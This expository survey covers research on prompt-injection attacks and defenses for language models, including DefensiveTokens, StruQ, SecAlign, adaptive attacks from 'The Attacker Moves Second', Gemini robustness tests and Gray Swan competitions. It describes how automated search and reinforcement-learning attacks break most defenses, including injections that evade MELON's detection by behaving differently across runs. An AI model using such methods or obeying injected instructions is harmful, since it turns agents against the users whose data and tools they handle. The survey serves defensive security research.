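StruQ and SecAlign alter the model itself, so every developer who uses the altered model gets the same trade-off between security and quality. DefensiveTokens, by Chen and colleagues including Sitawarin, lets each developer choose by leaving the model's weights unchanged and putting five artificial tokens in front of the input. A developer who handles only trusted text can leave out the tokens and use the original model.

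A language model turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that it can calculate with. Normally, every embedding belongs to a word or a piece of a word. Here the researchers started with five random lists t and used gradients to adjust them, minimizing

−log p(y | [t; x]),

which is StruQ's loss with the five lists placed before the input x. Only about 20,000 numbers change, and the training took an hour on four graphics processors. The result is unlike any real text. On one model, the sizes of the numbers in a defensive token add up to 4,332 on average, compared with 34 for an ordinary token. This may be why written warnings, which can only use ordinary tokens, protect so much less.

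The experiments covered four models with seven or eight billion parameters. In the largest benchmark, with 31,000 cases, hand-written injections succeeded about 27 percent of the time without a defense and 0.24 percent with DefensiveTokens. The success rate was between 0.20 and 0.51 percent with versions of StruQ and SecAlign, and above 11 percent with defenses that only add or rewrite instructions in the prompt. In a test where the attacker tries to make the model call a harmful tool, DefensiveTokens lowered the average success rate from about 27 to 5 percent, although the rate for one model, Qwen2.5, remained at 15.8 percent.

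GCG's success rate fell only from 95.2 to 48.8 percent. This was an adaptive test, as the attacker knew the defensive embeddings and used them in the search. These figures are averages, and the results vary widely between models. The table gives GCG's success rates in percent. The versions of StruQ and SecAlign it includes adjust only a small share of the model's weights.

| Model | No defense | DefensiveTokens | StruQ | SecAlign |
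|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 94.7 | 37.5 | 4.8 | 1.9 |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 96.2 | 24.6 | 10.1 | 1.0 |
| Falcon3-7B-Instruct | 94.2 | 59.4 | 73.1 | 81.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 95.7 | 73.6 | 65.4 | 64.9 |

SecAlign nearly stopped GCG on the two Llama models but failed most of the time on Falcon3 and Qwen2.5. The SecAlign paper had also reported very low GCG success rates, but it tested GCG only on Llama and Mistral models, which probably explains part of that result. Retraining all the weights with StruQ lowered GCG's success rate to 48.8 percent on Falcon3 and 46.2 percent on Qwen2.5, which is better than SecAlign but still far from safe.

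StruQ did better on quality in the same experiments. On the 9,100-injection test, its score with Llama3-8B-Instruct rose from 18.9 to about 51. This time, the researchers had trained it on the model's own replies instead of answers from the standard collection, which helps the model keep its usual style. The earlier loss of quality therefore probably came from the training answers, not from separating prompt and data.

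In all these studies, the people who built a defense also chose the attacks used to test it, so the low rates show resistance to those attacks and not to ones designed later. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that unknown attacks may get past SecAlign and recommend combining it with other protections. *May I have your Attention?* (2025) then broke defenses of this kind with attacks that exploit the model's internal architecture.

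## Tests of other people's defenses and of Gemini

Sitawarin has also checked measurements that other researchers relied on. Some image defenses randomly blur, recolor or otherwise alter a picture before classifying it, so that an attacker cannot predict what the classifier will receive. In *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022), Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner showed that the attack used to test a leading defense of this kind was ineffective. They built the strongest version of the defense they could and a better attack against it. On ten classes of ImageNet, their attack reduced accuracy by 83 percent, compared with 19 percent for the usual attack on randomized defenses.

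A poor test can also exaggerate a threat. An adversarial patch is a sticker whose pattern makes a model misread the object it is stuck to. In *REAP*, Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues (2022) digitally placed patches on more than 14,000 traffic signs in real street photographs, matching the angle and lighting of each sign. The patches were less effective than earlier work had suggested, and a patch's success in simpler simulations did not predict its success in this test.

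Researchers usually test a robust classifier on images much like its training images. In *OODRobustBench* (2023), Li, Wang and colleagues, including Sitawarin, tested 706 models on other kinds of images and attacks. Robustness dropped severely, but models that did best in the usual test also tended to do best in the new ones.

*Mark My Words* (2023), by Piet, Sitawarin and colleagues, tested watermarks, statistical patterns that a developer builds into a model's text so that software can recognize it later. The best scheme needed fewer than 100 tokens for detection, with no visible loss of quality. The team thought some earlier researchers were too strict in requiring watermarked text to be statistically indistinguishable from ordinary output.

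The largest correction concerned models that look for security flaws in code. Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024), with Sitawarin as fourth author, introduced a data set called PrimeVul in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*. Older data sets contained many wrong labels and had copies of the same code in both the training and the test data. One model's F1 score was 68.26 percent on an older data set and 3.09 percent on PrimeVul. F1 is high only if a model finds most of the flaws and raises few false alarms.

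### Twelve defenses, four kinds of attack

*The Attacker Moves Second* did the same for language-model defenses, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organizations, released the paper in October 2025. Nasr and colleagues then presented it at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. They tested 12 defenses of four kinds:

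- Three change the prompt. Prompt Sandwiching, for example, repeats the user's request after the untrusted data, and Spotlighting uses markers to set that data apart.
- Three train the model on attacks. These are StruQ, Meta SecAlign (a large model that Meta trained with a version of SecAlign) and Circuit Breakers, which targets jailbreaks.
- Four use a separate program to detect attacks: Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor.
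- Two, Data Sentinel and MELON, run a hidden check that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about.

In every attack, the attacker repeatedly proposes inputs, scores the results and uses the most promising inputs to write the next batch. The researchers did this with gradients, reinforcement learning (which rewards an attacking model for successful inputs and adjusts its weights), a search program and people. They used gradients against only one defense, and they think gradient attacks on language models are still unreliable.

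Sitawarin built and ran the search attack, which borrows from AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that improves computer programs by repeatedly altering them and keeping the best versions. Gemini 2.5 Pro reads some of the earlier attempts and the target's responses, then writes new attempts. Another model rates each attempt from 1 to 10. Without these ratings, the only feedback would be whether an attempt had worked, and the search would be little better than guessing. PAL had solved the same problem with token probabilities, which many companies don't provide. The program also keeps good attempts of different lengths and styles, so that the search doesn't narrow to one idea too early.

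The search could use up to 800 queries per scenario in AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates a workplace where an agent uses tools such as email and a calendar. The table gives results in percent. "Usefulness" is the benchmark's score for how well the agent does its ordinary tasks, and "static" is AgentDojo's own fixed attack.

| Defense | Usefulness, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Static ASR, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search ASR, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search ASR, GPT-5 Mini |
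|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74 | 30 | 100 | 75 |
| Spotlighting | 75 | 28 | 99 | 47 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 73 | 21 | 95 | 69 |
| Protect AI | 39 | 15 | 90 | 81 |
| PIGuard | 39 | 0 | 71 | 49 |
| PromptGuard | 72 | 26 | 94 | 75 |
| Model Armor | 59 | 28 | 90 | 56 |
| MELON | 58 | 0 | 89 | 71 |

On GPT-5 Mini, the static attack never succeeded, even with no defense, but the search broke the undefended model in 75 percent of cases. Testing with the static attack alone would have made that model look perfectly secure. Of the defenses tested on Gemini, PIGuard resisted the search best, but it cut the agent's usefulness almost in half.

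StruQ, which Sitawarin had helped to design, failed in every case tested. The reinforcement-learning attack usually worked by using text that looked like system instructions. It placed this text before the data, whereas StruQ's training examples had the planted instruction at the end, which may have made the attack easier. The attacking model had also learned to score highly just by repeating the target word many times, so the researchers checked every successful attack by hand.

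Meta SecAlign's developers had reported a 2 percent attack success rate on AgentDojo. In this study, the static attack reached 5 percent and Sitawarin's search reached 96 percent. Nasr and colleagues conclude that the defense gives essentially no protection against an adaptive attacker. But it did slow the search. A typical successful search needed 37 queries against Meta SecAlign, compared with 14 against the undefended Llama model it was built from.

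MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless task in place of the user's request, and raises an alarm if the agent makes the same tool calls again. The search succeeded against MELON on a Llama model 76 percent of the time without knowledge of the defense. When the researchers described MELON to the attacking model, it soon wrote injections that behaved differently in the two runs, and the success rate rose to 95 percent.

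### People against the search program

For the human attack, the researchers held an online competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. People succeeded in all 29 scenarios that both they and the search program attempted, while the program succeeded in 69 percent of them.

This comparison favors the people, because a scenario counted as broken if any participant broke it, while the program had only one run at each. Three participants tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them broke 75 percent, slightly more than the program did, and the program beat the other two. As a group, though, people found weaknesses that one run of the program missed. Several runs might have closed some of the gap, since the program's results varied a lot from run to run.

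### Budgets and fair comparison

Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that their attackers had far more resources than a typical criminal and that the study doesn't rank the defenses on one scale. They deliberately did not consider the resources an attack required. They followed each defense's original test as far as they could, and they warn that the resulting numbers are not necessarily comparable across defenses.

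The objection about budgets is weaker for the search attack. In most settings, half of the successful searches needed fewer than 60 queries, which an ordinary customer could afford, and the search rarely improved after 100 to 200. The reinforcement-learning attack demands more because the attacker has to train a model. The researchers believe a larger budget would break GPT-5 Mini nearly every time, but they did not test this.

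The lack of a common scale matters more to someone choosing a defense. A company can't tell from a list of broken defenses which one would stop the most amateur attackers, and the paper recommends keeping detectors for that purpose, as one part of a larger system. It says an evaluation can only "*fail to prove that the defense is broken!*" Its main advice is that people who propose defenses should spend time trying to break their own work by hand, publish the code, and make it easy for others to attack. Human testers should get full details of the defense. Automated attacks are a minimum test, and developers should not tune a defense to pass them.

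### Controls outside the model

The study left out an important group of defenses, those that treat the language model as a part that an attacker may take over. In one of these, CaMeL (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025), a model turns the user's request into a plan before it sees any untrusted data. An ordinary program then carries out the plan, tracks where each piece of data came from, and blocks actions that break its rules. If a user asks for a summary of the day's emails, the plan has no step for sending mail, and nothing written in an email can add one.

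Nasr and colleagues skipped CaMeL and similar systems because their attacks were bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. They add that such systems suit only some tasks and make agents noticeably less useful. A user who asks an agent to read an email and follow its instructions needs a plan that depends on the email. A fixed plan also does not guarantee that the content is trustworthy. In the résumé example, the program would still only print a score, but a planted line could raise that score from 4 to 10.

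Later tests are encouraging but few. Progent, a related system, checks each tool call against a written policy. On AgentDojo, with a small open model as the agent, it lowered the attacks' average success rate from 25.8 to 4.2 percent. An attack written by hand to target Progent succeeded 2.6 percent of the time. That test used a single attack template and no automated search, so it was much weaker than the tests that broke the 12 defenses. The developers of CaMeL and several similar systems had relied on static benchmarks.

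### Testing Gemini

Google DeepMind had already published its own tests of Gemini in May 2025, in a report that Sitawarin is credited with helping to write. To test the email-theft scenario, Shi and colleagues wrote thousands of imaginary conversations in which a user mentions something private, such as a passport number, and then asks Gemini to summarize the latest email, which contains the attacker's text. The attacker doesn't know the private detail in advance, so the same text has to work across many conversations.

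They used three main attacks. The first was a version of TAP. In the second, Actor-Critic, one model writes injections and another suggests improvements, guided by the target's probabilities. The third, Beam Search, adds random tokens to a plain request and keeps those that make the theft more likely. Against Gemini 2.0 with no defense, at least one of the three succeeded in over 70 percent of test conversations in every setting. Creating a highly successful injection cost less than $10.

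The researchers then added eight defenses, one at a time. For each, they compared static injections, developed against the undefended model, with adaptive ones developed against the defended model. The adaptive version did at least as well in 16 of 24 pairings. The static version did better in the other eight, so careful testing requires both. In those eight, the defense probably gave the attacker confusing feedback without removing the weakness.

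Google trained Gemini 2.5 on successful injections paired with replies that ignored them and did the user's task. The training data included the email tool but not the calendar tool. The table compares adaptive attacks on the two versions, in percent.

| Attack | Email: Gemini 2.0 | Email: Gemini 2.5 | Calendar: Gemini 2.0 | Calendar: Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8 | 53.6 | 100 | 94.6 |
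| Actor-Critic | 66.2 | 40.8 | 96.8 | 59.6 |
| Beam Search | 74.8 | 4.2 | 98.6 | 0 |

Shi and colleagues describe this as an average reduction of about 47 percent, but their figures show a drop of 47 percentage points, which is larger. The training almost completely stopped the attack that uses random tokens. It helped much less against attacks written in fluent text, and TAP still nearly always worked on the calendar. The two versions also differ in many other ways, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the training.

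In a static test of 1,799 prompts containing injections developed against Gemini 2.0, the attack success rate fell from 92 percent on Gemini 2.0 to 18 percent on Gemini 2.5. The researchers say they would have overestimated Gemini 2.5's robustness if they had relied on this test alone.

Tests of Gemini since early 2024 showed that its resistance to prompt injection did not improve along with its general abilities. Sometimes its resistance got worse, because a model that follows instructions better may also follow an attacker's instructions better. Training Gemini against injections caused no noticeable loss of general quality, unlike much of the adversarial training on images.

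The report recommends several layers of defense. In the calendar test, adding a written warning not to reveal private information cut TAP's success rate on Gemini 2.5 from 94.6 to 6.2 percent. With the same warning, the rate on Gemini 2.0 was 10.8 percent, so most of the protection came from the warning rather than the newer model. But the warning would get in the way of users who want to share their own details with someone they trust, and the researchers suspect it may fail against attacks with more steps. All these tests used the model by itself, and the public product has further safeguards, so the rates overstate how often an attack on a real user would have worked.

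### Prompt injection in 2026

The security company Gray Swan has run a similar public competition with government institutes and several AI developers. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. In 32 of the 41 scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer to the user showed no sign of it. Attacks succeeded against all 13 models, at rates ranging from 0.5 percent of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

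These rates are far lower than the 90 percent and more in the earlier study, partly because they were calculated differently. Dziemian and colleagues divided successes by all attempts, including those of beginners, while the search attack was counted as successful in a scenario if any of its 800 queries worked. The participants could also read the conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, advantages that a real attacker would often lack.

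According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, Gray Swan kept running rounds of the competition through August 2026, and a three-week public contest then offered large prizes for attacks on agents as companies deploy them.

Developers now report results on a benchmark made from the competition's attacks. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1, from September 2026, reports a 0.1 percent chance that an attack succeeds in one attempt and a 1.0 percent chance within 15 attempts. For Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another company, the chance within 15 attempts was 9.2 percent, and for most others it was between 24 and 53 percent. The attacks are static and were chosen because they had worked on many models.

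The same document cites *The Attacker Moves Second* on the danger of relying on such tests, and adds results from Shade, an attacking program that Gray Swan trains. On coding tasks, with 200 attempts at each scenario, Shade broke Fable 5.1 in 31 of 40 scenarios, and in 18 with Anthropic's extra detectors switched on. Claude Opus 5 did worse than Fable 5.1 on the static benchmark but better against Shade, which succeeded in 2.68 percent of attempts on Opus 5 and 9.26 percent on Fable 5.1. Even the Shade tests were only partly adaptive, because Gray Swan had trained Shade on earlier Claude models and did not adjust it to the new ones.

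The static scores also become outdated quickly. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier on Security, 2026) reports that in July, the attack success rate against Opus 5 was 2.0 percent within 15 attempts. By September, the rate had risen to 4.8 percent, probably because the benchmark now included Gray Swan's newer attacks.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models ranked differently depending on the test. In the company's own tests of indirect injection, attacks had the highest average success rate against Sol, at 3.77 percent, and the lowest against Luna, at 2.94 percent, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). On Gray Swan's benchmark in July, Luna did worse than Sol, with attack success rates of 43.9 percent and 20.0 percent respectively within 15 attempts.

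The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports that, with Anthropic's safeguards in place, attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent failed in all 129 scenarios. It also mentions OpenAI's admission that prompt injection may never be fully solved. Security expert Bruce Schneier, who writes Schneier on Security, thinks that preventing it in general is impossible but that developers are getting much better at blocking specific cases.

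Persistence still helps attackers. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li had language models attack other language models over up to 15 rounds, changing tactics after each reply. The attacks succeeded 0 to 1 percent of the time in the first round and 8.3 to 19.0 percent of the time over all 15. Repetition alone may explain much of that rise, since 15 independent tries at 1 percent each would succeed at least once about 14 percent of the time. Overall success rates were similar against Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, but in one scenario the attacks succeeded 60 percent of the time against Opus and 7 percent against GPT-5.4.
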